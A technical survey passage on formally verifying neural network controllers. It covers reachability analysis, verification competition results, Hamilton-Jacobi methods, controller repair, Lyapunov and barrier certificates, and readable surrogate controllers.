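The lower line is smallest at x = 1 and the upper line is largest at x = 2, so x' lies in [0.5, 1.4]. This range is exact, and the next step is exact too because [0.5, 1.4] lies within one mode. The result depends on the choice of lines. The line 0.7x − 1 is also a valid lower bound for the second neuron, but using it would bring the lower end back to 0.2. In a network with hundreds of neurons, small gaps between the lines and the true outputs accumulate from layer to layer.

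A *zonotope* describes a set as a centre plus several fixed amounts, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. The starting set becomes x = 1.5 + 0.5e, where e is the unknown. After one step, a standard calculation gives x' = 0.864 + 0.45e + 0.086h, where h is a new unknown that covers the gap between the second neuron's bounds. Because e is the same unknown wherever it appears, the opposing effects of plant and controller cancel as they should. The enclosures are [0.33, 1.4] after one step and [0.16, 0.7] after two. They are slightly too wide but shrink along with the true sets.

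A *Taylor model* describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval that covers the error. Polynomials suit plants whose equations contain sines or products of speeds, because straight lines fit those terms badly.

Splitting the starting set also tightens the bounds. With ten pieces of width 0.1, interval arithmetic gives [0.43, 1.4] after the first step instead of [0.2, 1.7]. But the number of pieces multiplies with every added variable, like the cells in *Morse Graphs*, so splitting can't replace good bounds.

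### A network rewritten as a hybrid system

Programs for enclosing the runs of hybrid systems existed before researchers applied them to neural network controllers. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Verisig*, made such programs usable for networks by rewriting the network itself as a hybrid system. Their method works for networks of sigmoid neurons, which use the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from Beer's network. The slope of this function is σ(1 − σ). If t is an artificial time and g(t) = σ(tz), then

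dg/dt = z g(1 − g)

At t = 0, g is 0.5 for every input, and at t = 1 it reaches σ(z). For example, with an input of 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.881.

Each layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons follow this equation for one unit of artificial time. A jump then uses the weights to calculate the next layer's inputs and resets every g to 0.5. Real time does not advance until the last layer has produced an action, which then drives the plant. This rewriting is exact, so the only approximation comes from the program that encloses the runs, in this case Flow*, which uses Taylor models.

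Ivanov and colleagues first studied the mountain car, also used in Nasir and Zenati's tests, which has to build up speed to leave a valley. The policy had two layers of 16 neurons. By the usual convention, a policy solves the task if its average reward over 100 random starts is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues instead tried to prove a reward of at least 90 for every starting position from −0.6 to −0.4. They divided this range into 13 pieces and succeeded on 12, which took about eight to 24 minutes each. The proof failed for starts between −0.6 and −0.59, and a simulated run from −0.6 then earned a reward of 88. They suspect that too few training runs had started near that end, and they suggest retraining with more of them.

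The second case study was a quadrotor with six state variables. Its network, with two layers of 20 neurons, imitated a predictive controller and chose among eight actions. Ivanov and colleagues proved that if the quadrotor starts within 5 centimetres of its planned path in each horizontal direction, it stays within 0.32 metres of the path for 30 steps, which keeps it clear of the obstacles. They divided the starting square into 16 pieces, and verifying each piece took between 11 and 59 minutes. The discrete actions made the proof slower, because different states in one enclosure can lead to different actions and the program has to compute the results of each one.

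### Results on twelve benchmarks

The annual "friendly competition" ARCH-COMP tracks what these programs can do by giving all participants the same plants, trained networks and requirements. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four programs, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, applied to 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) also covers 12 benchmarks and includes a fifth program, NNV.

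The programs differ mainly in how they track the way the action depends on the state. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the unknowns as well as sums. CROWN-Reach inserts linear bounds on the network into Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but zonotopes for the network. The table shows some of the 2025 results, with times in seconds.

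| Benchmark | State variables | Network (layers × neurons) | Time covered | Proofs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s, 50 actions | All five programs, 0.07 to 27 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s, 50 actions | CORA 8, CROWN-Reach 10, JuliaReach 16 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s, 30 actions | CORA 3.4, CROWN-Reach 3.5, JuliaReach 5.7 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 actions | CROWN-Reach 129, CORA 423 |
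| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 actions | All five programs, 2 to 405 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 actions | CORA 30, CROWN-Reach 3,485 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 actions | None |

The competition's problems are small. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no plant has more than 12 state variables. Some starting sets are also very narrow. In the attitude benchmark, each of the six variables starts within a range of 0.01. A proof covering three seconds from such a set is closer to a very reliable prediction of one manoeuvre than to a region of attraction.

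The number of state variables does not reliably predict how hard a system is to verify. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, while no program solved the cart-pole benchmark in full. In that benchmark, a four-variable controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the enclosure passes through the network 500 times and can widen each time. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of every variable to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

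Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say spacecraft docking is hard to verify because of its unusual safety rule, which allows higher speeds at greater distances. CORA's enclosure also grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, so that may not be the only reason.

The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The competition supplied two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on small sets of states instead of single states. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the first and 2 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the second. The number of neurons doesn't determine how hard a network is to analyse, so an engineer who will need a proof should plan for it during training.

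### When a proof fails

The competition records three outcomes. "Verified" means the enclosures never violated the requirement. "Falsified" means the program found an actual run of the model that violates it. "Unknown" means it found neither a proof nor a violation.

The interval-arithmetic table above gives an "unknown" result. Its last enclosure includes states above 5, but no run from [1, 2] goes there. In the quadrotor benchmark, JuliaReach's simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but its enclosures were too loose to prove it. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the controller, so it would have been a mistake to reject it by reading "unknown" as "unsafe".

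To show that a controller violates a requirement, a program must search for a run that breaks it. Manganaris and colleagues call this search *falsification* and note that failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA also encloses that single run, because rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation misleading. In the airplane benchmark, which has 12 state variables, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven actions. Falsification usually takes much less time than a proof because one violating run is enough.

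A verdict applies only to the model as specified, including its timing. In the pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV verified that the pendulum enters the required range of angles within half a second and stays there for the next half-second. immrax can only analyse a controller that updates continuously, and it found a run of that version that enters the range too late. The network and the pendulum were the same but the timing differed, so both verdicts can be correct.

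### Racetracks and footfalls

Switches also make an exact calculation harder, because it has to follow the parts of a set on either side of a switch separately. The set [1, 2], for example, straddles the switch at 10/7 and splits in two. If the parts straddle further switches, the number of branches can double each time, so a long run with many switches soon becomes unmanageable, even if the bounds within each branch are tight.

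The 2021 work on the racing car by Ivanov and colleagues avoids long runs altogether. They built tracks from five types of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. For each type they defined an entry region and an exit region, then set out to prove two things:

- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every exit region lies inside the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

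Together these cover a sequence of segments of any length, because a car that enters one segment correctly also enters the next one correctly.

A straight can be any length, so it needs a similar argument. Ivanov and colleagues looked for a set of headings, speeds and positions across the track that the car keeps returning to as it moves forward. They allowed the car to leave the set temporarily, since a car pointing slightly to the right drifts out before the network steers it back.

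Another group of networks identifies which segment the car is in from its laser readings, but a distant bend can look like a straight. The proof doesn't assume that the identification is correct, so it also covers runs in which the car briefly uses the wrong steering network.

The entry region that Ivanov and colleagues' program computed is only 8 centimetres wide and 24 long, with headings within about a third of a degree and a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second. Even so, they had to split it into 1,000 pieces for each turn. A piece took 6 to 12 hours on average, and some took more than 60. The four types of turn took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, spread over an 80-core machine.

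Only about 5% of that time went into passing sets of states through the networks. Much of the difficulty came from the laser scanner. When a ray might hit either of two walls, depending on where in the enclosure the car is, the program has to follow both cases. Timing added more work, because the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and the car can travel up to 25 centimetres into a new segment before the controller responds. Without this delay, 20 pieces per turn would have been enough. The networks also add to the difficulty, because their sensitivity to small input changes widens the enclosures and forces finer splitting. But verifying a hand-designed controller that used the same scanner would involve most of the same branching.

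Walking has switches too, and none of the competition's 12 benchmarks includes a foot striking the ground. Different runs in an enclosure reach footfall at different times, so for a while the enclosure contains both states in which the foot has landed and states in which it hasn't. The approach used for the racetrack would fit this problem well. An engineer could choose a set of states just after a footfall and try to prove that every run from it returns to the set at the next footfall. This would apply the Poincaré map to a whole set instead of to single states, and a proof for one step would cover any number of steps. But the quadruped gait that Akbari Hamed and colleagues analysed has 36 state variables, three times as many as the competition's largest plants.

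### Working backwards from failure

The programs described so far work forward from a set of starting states, whereas *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backward from the failure states to find every state that can lead to one. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to controllers that act on an inaccurate estimate of the state.

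If π is the policy and e the error in the estimate, the closed loop is

dx/dt = f(x, π(x + e))

Because the controller is fixed, a run from a given state depends only on the error and any outside disturbance. Lin and colleagues assume that an adversary chooses the error at every moment, within stated limits. They let l(x) be the distance from state x to the boundary of the failure set, counted as negative inside the set. V(x, t) is the smallest value of l along the worst possible run from x between time t and the end. If V(x, t) is positive, no sequence of errors within the limits can cause a failure during that time. A program sets V equal to l at the final time, then works backward in time to calculate V on a grid of states.

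In the one-variable example, suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. The worst errors can then keep x 0.14 away from zero, because 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.14. But they don't move the boundary at 5, because the motor is already at its limit there and pushes equally hard whether the reading is 4.9 or 5.1.

Lin and colleagues first examined an aircraft that steers along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. They set limits on the network's errors using its results on simulated images. The aircraft was safe when the limits covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but not when they covered 99.7%. With different values for the formula's two constants, it was safe at 99.7%. This guarantee holds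 only if the errors stay within the limits, and about one test image in 300 produces an error outside them.

They also studied a rover that navigates around obstacles with increasingly uncertain estimates in the dark. As a comparison, they simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state, using a predictive controller and random errors. These simulations missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation found. Random errors rarely push the rover consistently in the worst direction, and that is the case a safety analysis most needs to cover.

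Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV on a simplified version with one obstacle and a network controller. The set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. They attribute the difference to the *wrapping effect*, the error from enclosing each new set in an upright box. For example, a square rotated 45 degrees needs a box with twice its area, and the next step starts from that larger box.

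The grid restricts this method to a few state variables. At about 100 points per variable, as in the runway problem, a grid for the 12-variable quadrotor would need about 10²⁴ points. The method also approximates the values between grid points, so its guarantee depends on the grid being fine enough.

### Repairing an unverified controller

A failed proof gives an engineer some information about where to look but doesn't show what to change. The action that led to a crash may have come many steps before it, and retraining can introduce new failures elsewhere. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed proof to decide which actions to replace. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that, like decision trees, divide the state space into a finite number of cells and use one fixed action in each. They train these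 controllers by gradient descent, like ordinary networks, but the result is a digital circuit that a program can change one cell at a time.

ReachECO encloses the runs step by step until an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. It then searches for other actions that avoid the overlap. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches for a longer safe sequence from there. A solver then chooses one action for each cell so that all the repairs work together, staying close to the original controller where possible. ReachECO checks the changed controller again and either continues or reports "unknown". If the enclosures at one step all lie inside those of the step before, the proof holds for all time. In the one-variable example, this happens after one step from the starting set [0, 2], because the next set is [0, 1.4].

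In a cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues repaired all five of their trained controllers, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The repairs took about 19 seconds when the program was given only the crash states, and 2 seconds when it was also given every state from which a crash is unavoidable. For comparison, the researchers retrained ordinary networks with a safety-based reward, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test.

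They also repaired three controllers for spacecraft docking, the task on which the competition's programs had failed. In the least safe of the three, they changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. These were their own controllers, built with a finite number of cells. Designers who can choose the type of controller can pick one that is easier to verify, but the competition's docking network remains unverified.

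A controller that needed repair may have been safe already. In a navigation task, one controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but passed verification only after ReachECO changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues say these cells may correspond to rare failures or only to loose enclosures.

A small repair can also satisfy the safety requirement without making the controller useful. The half-strength controller from the first section fails from any start above 2.5. If the only requirement is that x stays below 5, the smallest repair is to use the full action of −1 when x is at least 4.583, because half strength would then take x to 5 or beyond. With this repair, a run from 3 stays between 2.5 and 5 forever. To rule this out, an engineer would also have to require that x return to zero.

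### What no program can decide

Better enclosures will not remove every "unknown". Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Henzinger and others that reachability is *undecidable* for sufficiently general hybrid systems. No program can correctly determine, in finite time and for every such system, whether the system can reach a given set of states. This is because a hybrid system can imitate a computer, with its variables as the memory and its switches as the instructions. A program that could always determine reachability could therefore also determine whether any computer program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

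The result applies equally to hybrid systems with hand-designed controllers, since it doesn't depend on neural networks. It still allows proofs for particular systems, such as the proof for the one-variable controller's region of attraction.

For a network on its own, without a plant, Ivanov and colleagues proved in the Verisig paper that the corresponding question is decidable if the network is sigmoid with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights and input ranges. For deeper sigmoid networks, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true. They also describe how to avoid undecidability for many closed loops by allowing a small tolerance in every condition. The program dReach works this way, but in their tests it could not handle more than a few dozen variables. They chose Flow* instead, which does not guarantee an answer but handled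 several hundred variables.

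## Proving stability and safety with certificates

The enclosures in the previous section cover only a fixed number of steps. A *certificate* is a function of the state that turns a claim about whole runs into an inequality about a single step. If the inequality holds throughout a suitable region, the claim holds for runs of any length. The idea goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 work, and it works the same way whether an engineer or a training program produced the controller.

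### A quantity that falls at every step

A *Lyapunov function* V gives each state a number that behaves like stored energy. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on checking such functions by computer, set out the conditions for a system that moves in steps. Let x* be the intended state, x' the state that follows x, and S a region that no run leaves. Every run from S settles at x* if

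- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

For the one-variable controller, we can use V = x². In the middle mode the state halves, so V drops to a quarter of its value. In the upper mode x' = 1.2x − 1, so V changes by a factor of (1.2 − 1/x)², which grows with x. For |x| ≤ 4, the factor is largest at x = 4, where it equals 0.95² = 0.9025, so V falls by at least 9.75% at every step.

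A smaller V means a smaller |x|, so the next state also lies within 4 of zero, and the same inequality applies to it and to every later state. Although the calculation covered only one step, it shows that V is at most 16 × 0.9025ⁿ after any number of steps n. This bound overestimates the time to approach zero, giving 117 steps for a run from 4 to come within 0.01 of zero when the actual run takes 15.

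The size of the region depends on κ. With κ = 0.01, the inequality holds for |x| up to about 4.88. No positive κ works for the whole region of attraction, |x| < 5, because the factor approaches 1 at the edge. V still falls at every nonzero state inside the region of attraction.

The half-strength network fails the same test because it moves the state from x = 4 to x = 4.3, which raises V from 16 to 18.49. The two networks have identical gain and phase margins, but evaluating V at a single state is enough to distinguish them.

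For a plant that moves continuously, the second condition becomes dV/dt ≤ −κV. The verifier must then also bound the slopes of V, because dV/dt depends on them.

### Keeping runs inside the region

Checking that V falls at every step within a region is not enough if a run can leave that region. Suppose V = x² + 100y² and the check covered only the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. A step from (0.9, 1) to (3, 0) reduces V from about 101 to 9, but it ends outside the square, where the check doesn't guarantee that V will keep falling.

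Verification programs for networks usually work on boxes, whereas the regions that runs can't leave usually have curved edges given by V itself. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, deal with this by checking that every state x in a box B meets at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the claimed region
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x' also lies in B

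The certified region is then the part of the box where V < ρ. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, and then took the largest region V < ρ that fitted inside without crossing its edges. Yang and colleagues compare the two methods on a two-variable system in which both variables shrink by 10% per step. With V = x² + y², the older method certifies a circle that covers 79% of the square box, and the new one certifies the whole box. In six variables, the corresponding ball would cover only 8% of the box.

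The older requirement can also make a proof impossible, because V must fall even at states from which the controller may be unable to recover. When Yang and colleagues applied this requirement to a six-variable quadrotor, their search program always found violations during training.

If V falls by more than it needs to, the certificate also covers disturbances. Li and colleagues prove that no run leaves the region V ≤ ρ if a disturbance adds at most ν to V(x') at each step and ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the one-variable controller with V = |x|, κ is 0.05 on |x| up to 4, so the state stays in that range even if a gust adds 0.2 to it at every step. If the 1.2 in the plant model should be 1.25, the error also shifts the state by at most 0.2 per step in that range.

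### Barrier functions

Sometimes an engineer needs to know only that a run stays out of danger. A *barrier function* h is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it. For continuous motion, the tutorial requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive constant α. The function h may fall, but the rate at which it may fall shrinks to zero at the edge of the set, so a run that starts inside never crosses the edge. For motion in steps, it is enough that h(x') ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0.

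A barrier function does not show that the system reaches its goal. The repaired half-strength controller from the previous section passes the test with h = 5 − x, although a run that starts at 3 never reaches zero.

Engineers also use *control barrier functions*, which require only that some available action satisfies the inequality at each state. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, a program needs to test only the extreme actions. Such a proof shows that the motor can produce a suitable action, but not that the policy will choose it. At x = 4, for example, the action −1 reduces x, but the half-strength network returns −0.5.

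### Training the certificate with the controller

Finding V by hand is hard for a plant with six variables and a network in the loop, so Yang and colleagues train it. They choose formulas that satisfy some of the conditions automatically. One option for V, if φ is a network and R a matrix of adjustable numbers, is

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where ε is a small positive number and the double bars add up the absolute values of the entries. Whatever the weights, this is zero at x* and positive elsewhere. The other option is a quadratic function with an adjustable matrix. They build the policy in a similar way, by subtracting the network's output at x* and adding the action that holds the plant there, so the goal is always a balance point. Training then has to make V fall and keep runs in the box:

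1. A program picks random states in the box and moves each one uphill on a measure of how badly the conditions fail. This technique, *projected gradient descent*, is cheap because it needs only slopes.
2. It adds the states it finds to a growing collection.
3. It adjusts the weights of V and the policy to reduce the violations in the collection.
4. It repeats the search with the new weights.

The training objective also rewards regions that include chosen states, which makes the certified region grow. Steep functions are harder to bound, so a penalty on large weights keeps the networks from becoming steep. Yang and colleagues begin with a small box and enlarge it during training.

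The search during training can miss a violation, so it doesn't prove that the conditions hold. After training, a verifier checks them over the whole box, and a bisection finds the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds. Earlier methods found violations by calling an exact solver during training, which was much slower. Yang and colleagues found that the faster search was enough when followed by one round of verification.

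According to Li and colleagues, training on violations typically needs specially designed starting weights and can still produce networks that are hard to verify. They recommend *certified training*, which uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The bounds come from sums and products of the weights, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects them. The program divides the box into pieces and changes the weights so that V is guaranteed to fall by more on each piece, splitting pieces that don't improve. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained only on violations.

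### How alpha-beta-CROWN checks the inequality

The verifier in both papers, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses the linear bound propagation from the previous section. It treats the plant, the policy and V as one calculation and works backwards from the output, for example V(x) − V(x'), to bounds that are linear in the state. It puts linear bounds on sines and products as well as on ReLUs, so the plant's equations need not be polynomials.

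A hand calculation in the same style shows why the program also splits the region. Suppose it has to prove that V = x² falls for the one-variable controller on [1, 4], where the next state is x' = 0.5x + ReLU(0.7x − 1). The line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval bounds it from above. The tangent to x² at the midpoint bounds x² from below, and the line joining the values of x'² at the ends of the range of x' bounds x'² from above.

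| Piece | Lower bound on the fall in V | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 4] | 0.27x − 1.77 | −1.5 | Inconclusive |
| [1, 2.5] | x − 0.8125 | 0.1875 | Proved |
| [2.5, 4] | 2.8375 − 0.46x | 0.9975 | Proved |

The true fall is at least 0.75 everywhere on [1, 4], but the first bound is too loose to show it. Splitting the interval once makes the lines fit more closely. On [2.5, 4] the neuron is always on, so its bound is exact.

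But on a piece that includes zero, [0, a], the same method gives a lower bound of −a²/4 at x = 0, which is negative however small a is. V doesn't fall at the goal, so any looseness in the bound there makes the proof fail. To avoid this, the tutorial allows a small tolerance, 10⁻⁶ in one example, or for continuous systems leaves out a small neighbourhood of the goal. With the 10⁻⁶ tolerance and κ = 0.1, the proof guarantees only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵. An engineer can cover the remaining neighbourhood with the linearised equations.

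Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a violation and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it calculates bounds over the whole box, and if the result is inconclusive, it splits the box into pieces. It can cut a piece along its longest side, or along the side with the greatest width times slope, because that cut is likely to improve the bound most. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out, the program returns "unknown". Its name refers to two other refinements. *Alpha* stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines for the ReLUs, and *beta* for the multipliers the program uses when it splits a neuron into its on and off cases instead of splitting the box.

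### From pendulums to quadrotors

The tutorial's Lyapunov examples, which include an oscillator called the Van der Pol system, have two state variables and mainly demonstrate how to write the problem as code. Yang and colleagues give verification times for larger systems:

| System | What the controller receives | Variables in the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 s |
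| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, hovering | Full state | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, constant height | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 h |

The times exclude training. When the controller doesn't receive the full state, a second network, called an *observer*, estimates it. The proof must then account for the estimation errors as well as the state, which doubles the number of variables. It covers wrong initial estimates but assumes noise-free sensors.

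The angle-only pendulum's motor can supply only a third of the torque gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. Earlier work on neural Lyapunov functions allowed more than eight times gravity's torque, which makes the problem far easier. The certified region reaches the edges of the box that Yang and colleagues searched, so the box limits its extent in places.

Eight variables is still few. Yang and colleagues call the dimensions "moderate" and note that earlier neural methods with proofs had handled no more than two or four. Werner and colleagues fitted their Lyapunov function to HALO's compressed state for a humanoid with 59 variables, but they tested the function by sampling and did not prove that it holds.

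### The quadrotor in VNN-COMP 2025

An annual competition for network verifiers now includes Lyapunov problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called LSNC-ReLU, in which the controller and V come from certified training. The plant is also a neural network, fitted to the motion of a quadrotor in a vertical plane. Using a network for the plant means the whole problem contains only ReLUs and no sines or cosines, so more verifiers should be able to attempt it. The combined network has six inputs and 275 parameters.

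Each problem is to determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds on a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. alpha-beta-CROWN proved that it holds in 68 of the 80 problems and found violations in the other 12. The rules limited each benchmark to six hours, or an average of four and a half minutes per problem.

This is good evidence that the verifier can settle six-variable Lyapunov problems quickly, but weaker evidence about quadrotors. A proof on a ring shows only that V falls there, so the states the ring encloses need a separate proof. A violation in a ring means this V can't certify any region containing the violating state. The proofs are also about the fitted network, so they apply to the original quadrotor equations only if the fitting error is small enough.

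The competition is also weak evidence of how alpha-beta-CROWN compares with its rivals on this problem, because the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and no other program has a listed result. The same team reports that a new technique, which discards parts of the box as it goes, cut the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

Several programs attempted *cersyve*, another group's benchmark of safety certificates. Its tasks have two to six state variables, and each problem combines the plant, the policy and the certificate in one network. Each task has a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one.

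| Program | Proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 |

A sixth program, CORA, gave 11 correct answers and one wrong one. Finding violations was evidently easier than proving that there were none.

A false proof is worse than no proof. In one benchmark, each of the 50 problems contained a violation planted where ordinary searches would struggle to find it. alpha-beta-CROWN, whose team also designed the benchmark, found all of them. NeuralSAT claimed proofs for 12 of the problems and CORA for 18, which Kaulen and colleagues think are probably signs of bugs. Yang and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier method for neural Lyapunov functions. Its program had skipped parts of the box for a six-variable aircraft, and the corrected version could no longer complete the proof. An engineer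 who relies on a certificate should therefore check it with a second program if possible.

### Against classical designs

*Linear-quadratic control* is a standard way to design a controller by hand. The engineer linearises the plant and chooses weights for the squared deviations and squared commands. Solving a Riccati equation gives the control law that minimises the weighted total. The solution also gives a quadratic Lyapunov function as a candidate certificate.

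Yang and colleagues compare their hovering controller with a linear-quadratic one, limited to the same motor strength, by plotting slices of the two certified regions. The regions are six-dimensional, so these slices don't determine the ratio of their volumes. The comparison also changes V along with the controller. The neural controller's V was trained to make the region large, while the linear-quadratic controller's V comes from its Riccati equation. In the F/A-18 study, a better V made the certified region for the original control law almost four hundred times larger, so a fair test would also give the linear-quadratic controller an optimised V.

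The sum-of-squares method used for the F/A-18 is a better classical benchmark, but it requires polynomial equations. The quadrotor's lidar distance isn't polynomial, because it is the height divided by a cosine and cut off at 5 metres. The neural method can handle this problem, which sum-of-squares methods can't do directly. Its advantage in scale is less clear, since the neural proofs cover at most eight variables and the sum-of-squares method also handles seven to ten.

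### Policies that already exist

Yang's controllers and the one in the competition's quadrotor benchmark were all built to be certified. A policy from ordinary reinforcement learning comes without a V, and its networks weren't built to be easy to bound.

In principle, a V exists for any policy that brings the plant to its goal quickly enough. One choice is the sum of the squared distances from the goal at the current step and all later steps. Each step removes the first term, so the sum always falls. For the one-variable controller, this gives V = 4x²/3 in the middle mode. At x = 4 the sum is about 75, whereas 4x²/3 would be 21, and the sum grows without limit as x approaches 5. An engineer could estimate such sums from simulated runs of a fixed policy, fit a network to them and try to verify the result. It is hard to find a V that is accurate enough to fall everywhere and simple enough to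 bound.

Ordinary training also leaves small defects that make it impossible to certify stability at the exact goal. Suppose a learned policy returns −clip(0.7x − 0.01, −1, 1). Near zero, the closed loop is x' = 0.5x + 0.01, which settles at 0.02. This controller is as good as the original for most purposes, but V = x² fails as a certificate because at x = 0 it rises from 0 to 0.0001. The engineer can certify the point 0.02 instead, or correct the policy's output by a constant, as Yang's formula does. The corrected policy is a new controller and needs its own tests. A chaotic walking policy, like those Young and Pugeault measured, has no resting point to certify, so a barrier function for keeping the robot upright would suit it better.

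Engineers design their own controllers to be analysable, so it would be unfair to count training for verifiability against learned controllers. Engineers choose linear laws partly because the mathematics is easy, and linear-quadratic design produces a Lyapunov function along with the law. Akbari Hamed and colleagues tuned their quadruped's control law until it passed the stability test. Training a policy together with its certificate follows the same practice and is advisable for any new controller that needs a proof.

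That reply doesn't help with a policy already in use, and training for a certificate may not suit every task. Yang's objective rewards a large certified region but has no term for speed or energy use. The tasks are balancing, hovering and following a path, and each has a single state or path to return to. Reinforcement learning is most attractive for tasks that are harder to describe this way.

The evidence on certifying existing policies is thin but not entirely negative:

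- Yang and colleagues ran their verifier on networks that another group had trained, and certified larger regions than that group's own method. Verification can thus be separate from training, though those networks also came with a V.
- The fine-tuning in *cersyve* applies to the certificate. An engineer could use the same approach with a fixed policy, but the benchmark's description leaves open how its policies were trained.
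- Ivanov and colleagues' proof for the racing car covers runs of any length without a Lyapunov function, but at a far higher cost in computation.

The F/A-18's flight controller is the best precedent among hand-designed controllers for certifying a finished design, but its analysts could fit polynomials to the whole closed loop. Engineers can't do this for a trained policy with hundreds of neurons, so they may have to retrain the policy, or fit a simpler controller that imitates it and certify the simpler one instead.

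## Replacing the network with a controller people can read

A *surrogate controller* is a simpler controller that imitates a trained network. It may be a formula, a short program, a decision tree or a set of linear laws. Training the network is useful even if the surrogate replaces it, because the network can supply as many examples of good control as fitting the surrogate requires.

### Imitating the network's actions

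The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, fits the surrogate to recorded pairs of states the network visited and actions it took. Small errors can then carry the surrogate into states that the network never visited, for which it has no examples. The DAgger algorithm instead runs the surrogate, records the action the network would have taken in each state reached, adds these pairs to the data and fits the surrogate again. A variant gives more weight to states in which the worst action would be especially damaging.

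Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used these methods to fit about 40,000 surrogates, including linear laws, decision trees and small networks. On classic control tasks such as the mountain car, the surrogates almost always earned as much reward as the original network. On simulated robots and Atari games, they earned much less on average, even with the best imitation method. No type of surrogate was best on every task, though small networks tended to do best on the control tasks and trees on the games.

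"Readable" is also hard to define. Kohler and colleagues wrote out each surrogate as a plain sequence of operations, then measured its length and the time needed to calculate one action. The two measures can rank surrogates differently, because a large tree takes a long time to read but calculating an action uses only one path through it. A small network may be easier to read than a very deep tree.

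### A close copy with a smaller region of attraction

Suppose an engineer fits a surrogate to the two-neuron network u = −clip(0.7x, −1, 1) and gets

u = −clip(0.7x, −0.8, 0.8)

The surrogate's action never differs from the network's by more than 0.2, and the two are identical for |x| up to 8/7. Over the range from −5 to 5, the surrogate accounts for about 96% of the variance in the network's action. But the surrogate's balance point is at x = 4, where 1.2x − 0.8 = x, so its region of attraction is |x| < 4 instead of |x| < 5. Starting from 4.5, x returns to zero under the network but grows without bound under the surrogate. Near the boundary, the motor's push barely exceeds the plant's growth of 0.2x per step, so each 0.1 reduction in the push moves the boundary inward by 0.5.

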